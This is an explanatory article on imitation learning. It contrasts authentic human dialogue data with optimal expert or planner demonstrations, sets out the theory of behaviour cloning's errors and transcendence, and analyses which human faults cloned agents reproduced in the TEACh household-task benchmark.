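# Real Human Dialogue or Expert Demonstrations: Authenticity and Optimality in Imitation Learning

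## What is the difference between real human dialogue and expert demonstrations as training data?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task from recordings of someone else doing it. Engineers use it when trial and error would be dangerous or when nobody can write a formula for scoring behaviour. Steering a car from camera images was one of its first applications. Human dialogue data are records of people talking, and often acting, while they pursue a goal, with their mistakes left in. These records resemble the situations the agent will meet in use more closely than expert demonstrations do. Expert demonstrations come from a skilled person or a computer program and are meant to show the task done well, so they are closer to the behaviour the agent's builders want.

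In *Don't Copy the Teacher*, Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) quote the start of a dialogue between two people in a simulated kitchen. One knows the task and types "Prepare coffee in a clean mug", adding that the mugs are in the microwave. The other, who controls a simulated robot, asks "How many do I need?" and learns that one is enough. The robot's player then has to find the mug, wash it in the sink and switch on the coffee machine. Some players also pick up a saltshaker on the way, for no reason given in the dialogue. Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021), in *TEACh*, collected more than 3,000 household sessions of this kind. Their software counts the coffee task as done when the kitchen contains a clean mug full of coffee, and the robot's players needed about 55 actions on average to complete it.

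A planner, which is a program that uses full knowledge of the environment to compute a shortest or valid solution to a task, would leave a very different record from human dialogue. Padmakumar and colleagues print a line of output from a hand-written program that navigates with a planner: forward, forward, turn right, look up, pick up the mug, followed by two numbers for the mug's position on the screen. The output contains no questions because the program's inputs already include the location of every mug.

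### Policies, demonstrations and behaviour cloning

From either record, the agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability π(*a*|*s*) of each action *a* in each situation *s*. If the agent follows spoken or written requests, the situation includes the words so far as well as the camera image. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions that a person or program, called the demonstrator, took in them.

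Much of the literature calls the demonstrator "the expert". Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, prefer "teacher", because the demonstrator may or may not have expert knowledge. The distinction matters because the simplest training method does not account for the demonstrator's skill.

That method is behaviour cloning: training a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's next action. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives it as follows. Cut all the demonstrations into pairs, each consisting of a situation and the action taken in it. Ask how probable the recorded actions would be if the policy had been choosing. Treating the pairs as independent, that probability is the product of π(*a*|*s*) over all of them. Then take the logarithm, which turns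 the product into a sum without moving its maximum. Training looks for the policy parameters θ (usually the weights of a neural network) that

maximise Σᵢ log π_θ(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ),

where *i* runs over every recorded pair.

Suppose the recordings contain the same situation 100 times, mug in hand and sink in view, and people put the mug in the sink 90 times and made a detour to pick up the saltshaker 10 times. If the policy gives the sink probability *p* and the saltshaker 1 − *p*, the sum is 90 log *p* + 10 log(1 − *p*), which is greatest at *p* = 0.9. The formula doesn't measure whether an action helps make coffee, so the best possible clone picks up the saltshaker one time in ten. A policy that never did so would get the worst possible score, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

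This is why Santana says behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally. Behaviour is optimal when no other behaviour would achieve the goal better by a stated measure, such as the number of moves. The sum also covers only situations that the demonstrator reached, so it does not limit compounding error, in which small mistakes grow because each one leads to situations the training data did not cover.

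### Ecological validity, from psychology to language interfaces

The case for recording ordinary people rests instead on ecological validity, which is how well data or findings carry over to real-world use. Psychologists have used the term for decades but still disagree about what it means.

Egon Brunswik, who coined the term "ecological validity", used it narrowly to mean the correlation between a cue and the property it indicates. In an example from *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, an observer has to guess a stranger's age from visible cues, and the ecological validity of grey hair is its correlation with the person's true age. Brunswik used a separate term, "representative design", for the idea that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. *Keep it real* recounts his complaint that psychology had a "double standard" because researchers chose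 their subjects with a wider population in mind but generally did not choose their tasks that way.

Later writers conflated the two ideas, as Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) describe in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*. In 1977 Urie Bronfenbrenner proposed another definition. He called a study ecologically valid to the extent that its subjects experience the environment the investigator thinks they are experiencing. A laboratory study can meet this definition if it examines how children react to a strange room, but a laboratory is a poor place to learn how they behave at home. In common use, though, the term came to mean resemblance to the "real world". The psychologist Kenneth Hammond objected that there is no such thing, since nobody has said what its properties are. Holleman and colleagues agree and ask researchers to specify the context they care about. The loose usage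 still persists. *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology*, a review of papers from 2013 to 2025, found ten studies, 14.1 per cent of its sample, that used "ecological" mainly to signal real-world relevance.

Among researchers who build language interfaces, meaning programs that people operate by talking or typing, the case for the term comes from de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*. Their definition is the modern one, generalisation to naturally occurring scenarios. Their procedure, however, begins by doing roughly what Hammond asked for, which is to say who will use the system and for what:

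1. Identify a population of users who would benefit from a language interface for some task, and who would do better with it than with the alternatives.
2. Collect conversations, and the actions that go with them, by simulating the interface.
3. Train a model on the result.
4. Let people from the same population use the model, and measure how satisfied they are.

The second step is difficult because nobody can record people using a system that does not exist yet. Researchers usually get around this with a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a human operator, the wizard, plays the machine. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the wizard turns it into a database query or a robot's movements. Ideally the user believes the machine is real, since people adjust their language to whoever is listening. De Vries and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep up this illusion in 2020, given how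 long a human wizard takes to respond, and they do not criticize datasets that lack it.

They do object to five other departures from the procedure, which they found across most recent benchmarks. The most obvious is synthetic language. The BabyAI benchmark, for example, uses a small grammar to generate instructions such as "open the yellow door, then go to the key behind you". Another is the artificial task, for which people seem unlikely to want a language interface. In GuessWhat, for example, a player asks yes-or-no questions to work out which object in a picture is the hidden one.

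The third departure, leaving out the people who would use the system, has the best evidence. VQA, a dataset of more than 750,000 questions about images, was motivated partly by helping blind people, but sighted crowdworkers wrote the questions, under instructions to stump a "smart robot". When a later project, VizWiz, collected questions from blind people, the questions were more conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21 per cent of them required reading text in the picture. Many of the photographs were too poor to answer from. Models built for the earlier kind of question performed poorly on the VizWiz data. Such measurements of the harm from inauthentic data are rarer in this literature than one might expect.

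The fourth difference comes from scripts and priming. In MultiWOZ, a dataset of travel and restaurant bookings, each crowdworker received a written prompt with the preferences to express and the fallback to accept, such as two nights if three were unavailable. A hotel search could therefore take at most two attempts, and users couldn't reconsider the restaurant after seeing the train times. Similarly, in ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks, a planner generated demonstrations for only seven kinds of goal. Crowdworkers then wrote the instructions while watching videos of those demonstrations, so using a planner affected the language as well as the actions.

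Finally, some benchmarks allow only a single turn. Natural Questions takes real queries from a search engine's logs, so the users and their needs are genuine, but it includes no follow-up questions. In a small study of people querying a database, cited by de Vries and colleagues, 36 per cent of questions depended on what had come before.

They advise beginning with the test data. Authentic recordings are expensive in bulk, but testing needs far fewer than training, and even a modest authentic test would show whether a model copes with real use. Training could continue with cheaper, less natural material. This is sensible, but they note a complication. A fixed recording can test the next reply only by assuming that everything before it went as recorded. If the system makes an error that no human wizard would have made, the user will respond in a way that appears nowhere in the data, so testing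 whether the system recovers requires live users.

### Authenticity and optimality are separate axes

Human dialogue and expert demonstrations differ in both realism and quality. Each can vary without the other, so a gain in realism does not have to reduce quality.

| | Close to optimal | Far from optimal |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded in real use** | A skilled analyst answering colleagues' actual questions about a database | Someone at home telling a helper how to make coffee, detours included |
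| **Produced for the dataset** | A planner's shortest route to a clean, full mug | A crowdworker copying phrases from a script |

An expert at real work has both properties. A scripted crowdworker may have neither. For example, one MultiWOZ user, working from a prompt, wrote "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", where most people would have typed two words. The procedure that de Vries and colleagues recommend is meant to produce data that belongs in the top left of the table. Its users have a real need and phrase it in their own way, and its wizard is competent to carry out the request. The authenticity comes from the user and the quality of the actions from the wizard, so one recording can have both.

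Datasets do not always fit neatly into one category. Padmakumar and colleagues let crowdworkers chat freely, but told one of each pair to pretend to be a robot and to open with "What should I do today?" Min and colleagues call these recordings more "ecologically valid", which is a relative claim and does not mean the dialogue was fully natural.

Demonstrations from a program are not always expert demonstrations. Padmakumar and colleagues wrote a pair of rule-based agents to play both roles, which took about 150 hours of engineering. The agents completed 55 per cent of the coffee tasks and averaged 120 actions, compared with 72 for pairs of people. Whether an action is optimal also depends on what the demonstrator could know. Opening a cupboard to look for a mug is a good move for a person who doesn't know where the mugs are, but a wasted one for a planner that has the whole kitchen in memory.

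Authenticity and optimality conflict in practice mostly because of money and habit. Once somebody has built a planner and a simulator, further demonstrations cost little more than computing time. Collecting data from people costs more. Padmakumar and colleagues spent $105,000 on 4,365 sessions, about $24 each, using crowdworkers who had passed a short tutorial. Skilled people serving real users would presumably cost more. Companies that run voice assistants have logs of real use, but they seldom release them because of customers' privacy and the logs' commercial value. A research group with an ordinary budget therefore tends to end up with data from either a planner or ordinary people.

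Comparisons between existing datasets are hard to interpret because several things change at once. Sessions in TEACh average 131 robot actions, compared with 50 in ALFRED. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) attributes the difference partly to inefficient planning by the human players and partly to the tasks being more complex.

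## Does behaviour cloning need its demonstrations to be optimal?

A behaviour clone can learn to act like its demonstrator even if the demonstrator is bad at the task, because the training formula does not measure how well the task is done. However, the clone usually ends up about as good at the task as the people or programs it copied, or somewhat worse. The common statement that behaviour cloning assumes an optimal expert does not distinguish between imitating the demonstrator and doing the task well.

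Let J be a policy's average score on the task, for example the share of kitchens in which it delivers coffee. The clone's shortfall from the best possible policy is then

J(best) − J(clone) = [J(best) − J(demonstrator)] + [J(demonstrator) − J(clone)].

The first bracket is the demonstrator's own shortfall, and the second is the copying loss. If the best policy can make coffee in every kitchen, people succeed in 80 per cent of kitchens and their clone succeeds in 65 per cent, then the demonstrators' shortfall is 20 points and the copying loss is 15. More recordings of the same people can reduce only the copying loss. That loss can be negative, because some clones outperform their demonstrators.

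Most of the theory is about the copying loss, the gap between the expert's score and the clone's. In *A reduction from apprenticeship learning to classification*, Syed and Schapire (2010) take the goal to be performing well relative to an observed expert. They prove that if the clone's error rate in predicting the expert's actions is ε, the gap is at most proportional to √ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes such results as "reducing" imitation to supervised learning, because a guarantee about predicting actions becomes a guarantee about performance. These guarantees are relative to the expert, so they don't ensure that the clone performs well if the expert is bad.

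Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, tested how good demonstrations need to be for one problem, assigning arriving patients to physicians with limited capacity. Their demonstrator was an optimisation program, which they could stop once its solution was within a chosen percentage of the optimum. Stopping at 2 per cent roughly halved the computation, and models trained on these solutions performed about as well as models trained on near-optimal ones. A likely reason is that errors in copying the demonstrations reduced performance by more than the 2 per cent gap did, though this is a single case study.

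Another of their demonstrators had access to all future arrivals, so its assignments were the best possible in hindsight. Policies trained on it did worse than policies trained on an expert that planned for several possible futures. The learner's input did not include the future arrivals that explained the first demonstrator's choices, just as a household robot's observations do not include the location of a hidden mug that a planner walks straight to. The first demonstrator's own shortfall was smaller than the second's, but the loss from copying it was larger by more than that difference.

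### How copying errors grow

A clone's error rate, ε, is the probability that it picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the number of wrong actions in a task of T steps can grow with the square of T, rather than staying near the εT one might expect.

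To see why, suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1. Until the clone first departs from the demonstrator's behaviour, it meets only situations that the demonstrator would also have reached, so ε describes how it acts. After that, nothing in the training data limits the damage, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. A departure at the first step can cost T, a departure at the second T − 1, and so on. If ε is the same at every step, the expected cost is at most

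ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

Errors concentrated at the start are worse. If the error probability averages ε over T steps, it can be as high as εT on the first step. An error there can add T to the total loss, which gives the full bound of εT².

Over 50 steps with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, a clone that recovers at once from each slip loses half a step per run on average, while one that never recovers loses about 11. Most real tasks fall somewhere in between. A robot that picks up a saltshaker by mistake can usually put it down again, but a car that has left the road may be stuck there.

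The bound depends on how often the clone disagrees with its demonstrator, not on the demonstrator's skill. In their experiments, Ross and Bagnell used a human expert as the demonstrator for a racing game and a near-optimal planner for a Mario game, and the argument applies equally to both. Their proposed remedy, like the later method DAgger, requires further access to the demonstrator during training.

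### When long tasks are no harder to copy

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra asked instead how small the error becomes when training maximises the sum of logarithms. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the central result. Suppose the learner chooses from a set of |Π| candidate policies after seeing *n* complete demonstrations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

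D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / *n*.

Here D is the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that the clone and the demonstrator give to whole runs of the task. D² is 0 if those probabilities are identical and 2 if the two never produce the same run. The number of steps does not appear on the right-hand side, so under the following conditions a long task is no harder to copy than a short one:

- The set of candidate policies contains the demonstrator's own policy.
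- Training uses the logarithmic loss and finds its optimum. Squared error and simple counts of wrong actions have weaker guarantees.
- The set does not grow with the length of the task. One network that makes every decision satisfies this. A separate set of parameters for each step does not, because log |Π| then grows with T.
- The score for a whole run lies between 0 and 1, as it does when a run simply succeeds or fails. If every step can earn a point, the bound on the loss has to be multiplied by T.

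Even in that last case, the loss grows in proportion to T, not T², at least if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. Ross and Bagnell's argument remains correct for a fixed ε, but the newer result adds that, with such a demonstrator, the chance of departing from the demonstrator's actions anywhere in a run shrinks as 1/*n* however long the run is, so the error per step must be smaller in longer tasks. Longer tasks did not increase the loss in Foster, Block and Misra's own experiments, which included Atari games.

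### The price of a variable demonstrator

The bound on D² translates into very different guarantees depending on how consistent the demonstrator is.

Take first a demonstrator who always chooses the same action in a given situation. Either the clone agrees with this demonstrator all the way through a run and earns the same score, or it departs somewhere and loses at most one point. The copying loss is therefore no larger than the probability of departing. Let *q* be the probability that the clone would repeat every action in one of the demonstrator's runs. For a consistent demonstrator, D² is the average of 2(1 − √*q*) over those runs, and since

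1 − *q* = (1 − √*q*)(1 + √*q*) ≤ 2(1 − √*q*),

the probability of departing is at most D². The copying loss then falls as 1/*n*.

When a demonstrator varies, the clone has to learn how often to take each action. In general, the loss is only guaranteed to be at most D, the square root of the earlier quantity, so this bound falls as 1/√*n*. In the example of the mug and the saltshaker, people chose the sink 90 per cent of the time. Estimating that share from 100 recordings typically gives an error of about 3 percentage points, and reducing the error to 0.3 points takes 10,000 recordings. If people had always chosen the sink, one recording would have been enough for that situation.

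In a realistic case with a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, a thousand consistent demonstrations guarantee a copying loss of at most 3.4 percentage points, while variable demonstrations need about 30,000 for the same guarantee. These are worst-case figures, and a wrong estimate of the proportions can also improve the clone's performance.

Behaviour cloning can learn more slowly from people because their behaviour varies, even when they are competent. A skilled cook may rinse the mug first on one day and start the machine first on the next. If both orders work equally well, misjudging how often the cook uses each doesn't make the coffee worse. Such errors matter when the alternatives differ in value, for example when a good driver occasionally takes the slower of two safe routes. With a planner that breaks ties by a fixed rule, the learner's error falls at the faster rate, provided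 the learner can see whatever the planner's choice depends on.

### When the clone cannot represent its demonstrator

That condition often fails. A person remembers what was said ten turns ago, and a planner may know the contents of every cupboard, while the policy may see only the current image. No candidate policy then matches the demonstrator exactly, which statisticians call misspecification, and the dependence on task length returns.

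Rohatgi and colleagues give examples in which the best available policy is at squared distance *d* from the demonstrator, but minimising the logarithmic loss selects one at a squared distance on the order of *d* × T, where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, a squared distance of 0.001 becomes 0.05 over 50 steps. The failure is even worse if every otherwise good policy gives probability zero to some odd thing that a person once did, because that one recording makes the loss infinite for all of them. This is a particular risk with authentic data, since records of people contain many such oddities.

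Rohatgi and colleagues limit the magnification to roughly T by smoothing the logarithmic loss and adding a validation step. This version needs the demonstrator's action probabilities as well as the actions, and a human demonstrator cannot supply those probabilities. They also prove that no objective that sums per-step losses can do better than a factor proportional to T in the worst case. A statistical procedure called the ρ-estimator avoids this growth with T, but the optimisation it requires is impractical. They show that, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant even for a simple family of sequence models. The recordings therefore contain enough information to avoid the growth, but extracting it takes too much computation.

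A policy that cannot fit everything also has to favour some behaviour over the rest, and cloning favours whatever is frequent. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, split the demonstrations into distinct behaviours, such as opening a drawer or moving a slider. They show that the training loss is

Σᵢ ρᵢ × (average mismatch on behaviour *i*),

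where ρᵢ is that behaviour's share of the recorded pairs and the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If the policy could fit every behaviour perfectly, each mismatch would be zero and the shares wouldn't matter. Otherwise the optimiser gives up accuracy where that costs least, on the rare behaviours. If most of the recording consists of a robot arm reaching for its goal and only a few moments show it avoiding an obstacle, the clone may learn to reach and not to avoid. The demonstrator may have performed both perfectly.

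### Why steering is harder to copy than words

Foster, Block and Misra's result suits actions that come from a list, such as words or commands like "turn right", but does not carry over to steering angles and motor torques. Suppose a demonstrator always steers at 12 degrees and the clone always steers at 12.001. The clone is nearly perfect by any practical standard, but the two never choose the same action, so the Hellinger distance between them is as large as it can be. No finite set of recordings can reliably reduce that distance.

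Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which is much worse than T². This can happen even when the expert is deterministic and changes its actions smoothly as the situation changes, and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of a push dies away exponentially fast. For any training method that uses only the expert's recordings, errors grow this fast in some of these systems if the clone is also smooth and deterministic.

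The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't show which system the clone is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but wouldn't imitate the expert, and anything the clone does to resemble the expert makes one of the systems unstable. In a simulation of a hard case of this kind, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

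Some remedies for this drift are already standard in robotics. In action chunking, the policy carries out a short sequence of actions before the next observation. In the simulation, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift, as did diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Ordinary cloning also works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible situations. The expert in this analysis is deterministic, so the spread has to come from varied starting positions, and the theorem does not support using careless demonstrators. If the system itself is unstable, recordings alone cannot prevent errors from growing exponentially, whatever the training method.

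### When a clone beats its teachers

So far the copying loss has been zero at best, but it can be negative. An example is a task of 50 decisions with three possible actions each, where a mistake at one decision does not affect the others. The demonstrator picks the right action 80 per cent of the time and each of the two wrong ones 10 per cent of the time. With enough data, a clone learns these probabilities exactly.

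If the clone samples each action from the probabilities it has learned, it gets all 50 decisions right with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about once in 70,000 runs, which is no worse than the demonstrator. If it always takes the most likely action instead, it gets all 50 right every time.

A setting called temperature allows choices between these two rules. The program usually raises each learned probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely action. At τ = 0.5, the probability of the right action in the example rises from 80 to about 97 per cent, and roughly one run in five has no mistakes.

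*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model outscoring the best of the experts who produced its data. The paper proves that a clone sampling at temperature τ = 1 cannot do this if every expert is equally likely to have labelled every situation. Such a clone reproduces the experts' average behaviour, so its score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's. Lowering the temperature removes this limit because the clone then favours the most common choice in each situation, as a vote would. It can then outscore a single expert whose errors are random, or every member of a group in which each expert is right about some situations and guesses in the others.

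In a test on chess, models with 50 million parameters each learned to predict the next characters in game records from Lichess, without being given a board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Low temperature improved the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on the average move, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders, which low temperature removes by favouring the move players choose most often.

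The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy version of one rated 2000. They found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated dataset, which supports this explanation. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because they could measure variety only in positions that came up more than 100 times, mostly openings and endgames, and variety in moves does not show that errors are independent. They also point out that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

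The right answer needs only more votes than any other answer, not a majority. In the example with three actions, a demonstrator who chooses the right action 34 per cent of the time and each wrong one 33 per cent of the time still produces a flawless clone, given enough recordings to detect the one-point lead. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a similar effect with invented facts. They created simulated experts who each knew a random fifth of the facts about a fictional world and had false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on text from 100 of these experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero, but scored close to the experts' own 20 per cent at temperature 1.

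Even a clone that samples can beat its teachers if they mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of questions on cryptography, and a cryptographer the reverse. Each averages 60 per cent over both fields. If each writes 90 per cent of the text in their own field, a clone that samples is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 per cent of the time. If each writes half the text in both fields, the clone is right only 60 per cent of the time. Abreu and colleagues also describe models that combine facts from different teachers to answer questions that none of them could answer alone.

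### Errors that demonstrators share

In that experiment with 100 teachers, the simulated experts all made their errors independently. Real people's errors are often correlated, and Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts tend to share misconceptions.

Most demonstrators might make the same mistake in five of the 50 decisions. Say the recordings of those five show that wrong action 60 per cent of the time, the right one 30 per cent and the other wrong one 10 per cent. The clone that takes the most likely action now makes exactly five mistakes in every run. More recordings from the same population would only confirm that those wrong actions are the most common. The clone that samples still makes no mistakes in about one run in nine million.

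How much the shared errors matter depends on the scoring. If each decision counts separately, the clone that takes the most likely action still gets 90 per cent right, compared with 75 per cent for its demonstrators. If one mistake ruins the task, the clone is certain to fail because of the five shared errors, whereas without them it would be certain to succeed.

Voting can also remove good behaviour that is rare. Suppose one person in three asks how many mugs of coffee are wanted, and the other two start work at once and sometimes make the wrong number. A clone that takes the most likely action never asks. The training data contain the better behaviour, but cloning doesn't measure which behaviour is better.

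Programs are at a disadvantage here because a flawed rule produces the same mistake every time the same situation comes up. If a faulty rule caused some of the failures of the hand-written agents that Padmakumar and colleagues built, further recordings would contain the same mistake. When people fail for different reasons, the right action still appears in the data and is sometimes the most common one.

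## What did agents learn from people's dialogues about household tasks?

TEACh, the collection of household dialogues that the coffee example comes from, let researchers count which human faults a clone reproduces. Padmakumar and colleagues paired a Commander, who knew the task, with a Follower, who controlled the robot. The Commander could look up where objects were but not touch anything, and the Follower learned about the task only through a text chat. The twelve kinds of task range from watering a plant to preparing breakfast.

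Of the 4,365 sessions collected, 3,320 ended with the task done. The dataset contains 3,047 of those, mainly because the simulator could not replay some sessions. It therefore excludes failed sessions but keeps the detours in successful ones. Followers took about 132 actions per session, compared with about 50 in ALFRED, where a planner generated the demonstrations. The average varied by task, from 52 for watering a plant to 295 for making breakfast.

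Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents*, sorted the 39,500 utterances by function. About 2,000 were requests for details such as an object's location, and almost 7,000 supplied such details, so Commanders evidently volunteer a lot of them. They also make mistakes. One Commander gave the wrong location for a mug, and the Follower had to ask for help. Another kept changing their mind about where some tissue boxes should go, which lengthened the Follower's route, and behaviour cloning treats that longer route as correct.

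### Two ways of testing a Follower

Execution from Dialogue History (EDH) cuts each session into segments at the points where somebody speaks. The agent receives the dialogue and actions so far, then has to act until the next utterance. A segment averages about 20 actions, about five of which involve handling objects, and the longest has 324. The agent succeeds if it makes all the changes that the recorded person made in that segment, such as moving a mug to the sink.

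Trajectory from Dialogue (TfD) gives the agent the whole conversation at once and requires it to do the task from the beginning. According to Min and colleagues, the agent succeeds if it meets the task's conditions, regardless of what the recorded person did.

In both tests, the agent reads a recorded dialogue rather than taking part in a live one. In TfD, it reads answers to questions it has not asked, including advice that the Commander gave only after something went wrong. EDH is closer to real use because the agent knows only what the people had said by that point, but each segment still starts from a situation that a person created. Both tests end a run after 1,000 steps or 30 failed actions. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from unseen environments, which are rooms absent from the training data.

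### The cloned baseline

Padmakumar and colleagues adapted the Episodic Transformer (E.T.), a neural network that other researchers had designed for ALFRED. It takes in the utterances, the camera images and the actions so far, and learns by behaviour cloning to predict the next action and the kind of object to use. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that such training does not account for imperfect demonstrations. Their version also joins all the utterances into one block of text, which removes the information about which action followed which remark.

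In 2021, the best version of E.T. completed 7.8 per cent of EDH segments in the validation data. On TfD, E.T. completed 0.5 per cent of sessions. E.T. made little use of the dialogue. A version that saw only the images completed 3.9 per cent of EDH segments, compared with 5.0 per cent for the basic version with language. Later agents do much better.

Human demonstrations alone don't explain E.T.'s weak results in unfamiliar rooms, because the original E.T. had the same problem before TEACh, when it learned from a planner's demonstrations. It completed 38 per cent of ALFRED's test tasks in rooms it had seen, but only 8.6 per cent in unseen rooms.

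### Counting people's faults

Min and colleagues searched the EDH segments for actions that did not serve the task. They looked in the logs for no-ops, which are sequences that end where they began, such as putting an object down and picking it up again. They also checked whether the person handled an object unrelated to the type of task, like the saltshaker in a coffee session. They judged by hand whether the actions matched the dialogue, because no program could check that.

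Of the training demonstrations, 26.8 per cent contained a no-op with an object, and 22.4 per cent contained a navigation no-op, such as turning right and then left. People handled unrelated objects in 14.1 per cent of the demonstrations, and their actions did not match the dialogue in 25.3 per cent. In one example, the Commander asks for a slice of tomato and says where the knife is, but the Follower does something else.

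Some of these actions probably had a purpose. Four turns in the same direction leave the robot facing the way it started but show the player the whole room. A player who puts a mug down twice may be correcting a bad first attempt, since Padmakumar and colleagues list trouble with placing objects among the common causes of failed sessions. Min and colleagues accept that people may have been gathering information, but doubt that this explains the extreme cases, in which someone repeatedly picks up and puts down the same object.

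Actions that don't match the dialogue can also show initiative. In one salad session, the Follower sliced the tomato and lettuce before the Commander asked. Gella and colleagues trained a model to predict a session's object interactions from its dialogue alone. About three quarters of its predictions were right, but they covered only about a third of what Followers did. Some of the actions it missed were presumably too obvious to mention, and others were unnecessary.

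### Which faults did the clone reproduce?

Min and colleagues then looked for the same faults in the output of three agents: E.T., Symbiote and FILM. Symbiote is a competitive system from the EDH leaderboard, and its developers supplied its output. FILM is an earlier system of Min and colleagues' own, which they adapted to TEACh. Symbiote and FILM are modular. One component turns the dialogue into a list of things to do, another builds a map of the room, and a fixed routine works out the individual steps.

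The table gives the percentage of EDH tasks in unseen rooms in which each fault occurred at least once.

| Fault | People | E.T. | Symbiote | FILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching an object off and on | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Opening and closing an object | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Putting an object down and picking it up | 28.3 | 47.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Any of these no-ops | 30.6 | 48.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
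| Handling an unrelated object | 13.6 | 20.3 | 30.6 | 12.1 |

The clone reproduced the faults in different proportions. Putting things down and picking them up, already the most common no-op, became much more common, while switching things off and on almost disappeared. Opening and closing stayed about the same.

Longer runs could explain much of the increase. If 28.3 per cent of 20-action segments contain a fault and the chance is the same at every action, that chance, *q*, satisfies

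1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰ = 0.283,

which gives *q* ≈ 1.7 per cent. At that rate, a run of 38 actions would contain the fault 47 per cent of the time. The clone could continue for up to 1,000 steps, so it may have committed this fault no more often per action than people did. Longer runs cannot explain the drop in switching, though, because 38 actions at the human rate would have raised that figure to about 3 per cent.

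### How a clone gets stuck in a loop

A constant rate also does not explain the repetition that Min and colleagues report. E.T. tended to repeat the same unnecessary actions ten or more times in a row, sometimes until the task ended. People eventually stop repeating an action, but an agent trained to imitate them can fail to learn why.

Suppose everyone needs three tries to get a mug to sit stably in a crowded sink. Each person puts it down three times, picks it up again twice, and walks away once it is stable. In the recordings, two out of three placements are followed by a pick-up. If the policy's input doesn't show whether the mug is stable or how many tries there have been, it can't tell the placements apart, and it learns to pick the mug up again with probability 2/3.

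A clone that samples from this probability picks the mug up twice on average, as people do. But it has no memory of earlier tries, so in (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent, of runs it picks the mug up at least ten times. A clone that always takes the most likely action never leaves the sink. Each repetition takes two steps, so it can pick the mug up 500 times before it reaches the 1,000-step limit.

If only one person in five had needed a second try, the recordings would show 20 pick-ups after 120 placements. Picking up would then be the less likely action, so a clone that always takes the most likely action would never repeat the placement. Always taking the most likely action can thus make a clone repeat a common fault endlessly but remove a rare one, much as voting removes independent errors but keeps shared ones. This fits two of the three no-ops in the table. The exception is opening and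 closing, which was rare among people and stayed about as common in the clone.

E.T. receives its own past actions, so in principle it could count its attempts. However, compounding error can again lead a clone into a situation that hardly any recording covers, such as having put the same mug down six times. The training data then contain few examples that would teach it to stop.

### Losing marks for leaving out a mistake

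The EDH score measures an agent against the changes the recorded person made, including changes nobody asked for. An agent that makes perfect coffee still fails if the person switched the coffee machine off at the end and the agent left it on, or the reverse.

Padmakumar and colleagues had tried to prevent this by keeping only segments whose changes contribute to the task. Even after this filtering, Min and colleagues found required changes with no direct connection to the dialogue in 35.6 per cent of the tasks. In 47.5 per cent of coffee tasks, the final setting of the machine was one of these changes. An agent that did only what people asked for in the dialogue could therefore fail more than a third of the test. The three agents completed only about 8 to 10 per cent of the tasks, far below this limit, but the scoring could already favour an agent that copied people's habits.

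EDH is also too easy in other ways. Some segments leave the agent almost nothing to decide, for example when it only has to put down an object it is already holding. Scores were much lower on TfD than on EDH, falling from 7.8 to 0.5 per cent for E.T. and from 10.2 to 2.9 per cent for FILM.

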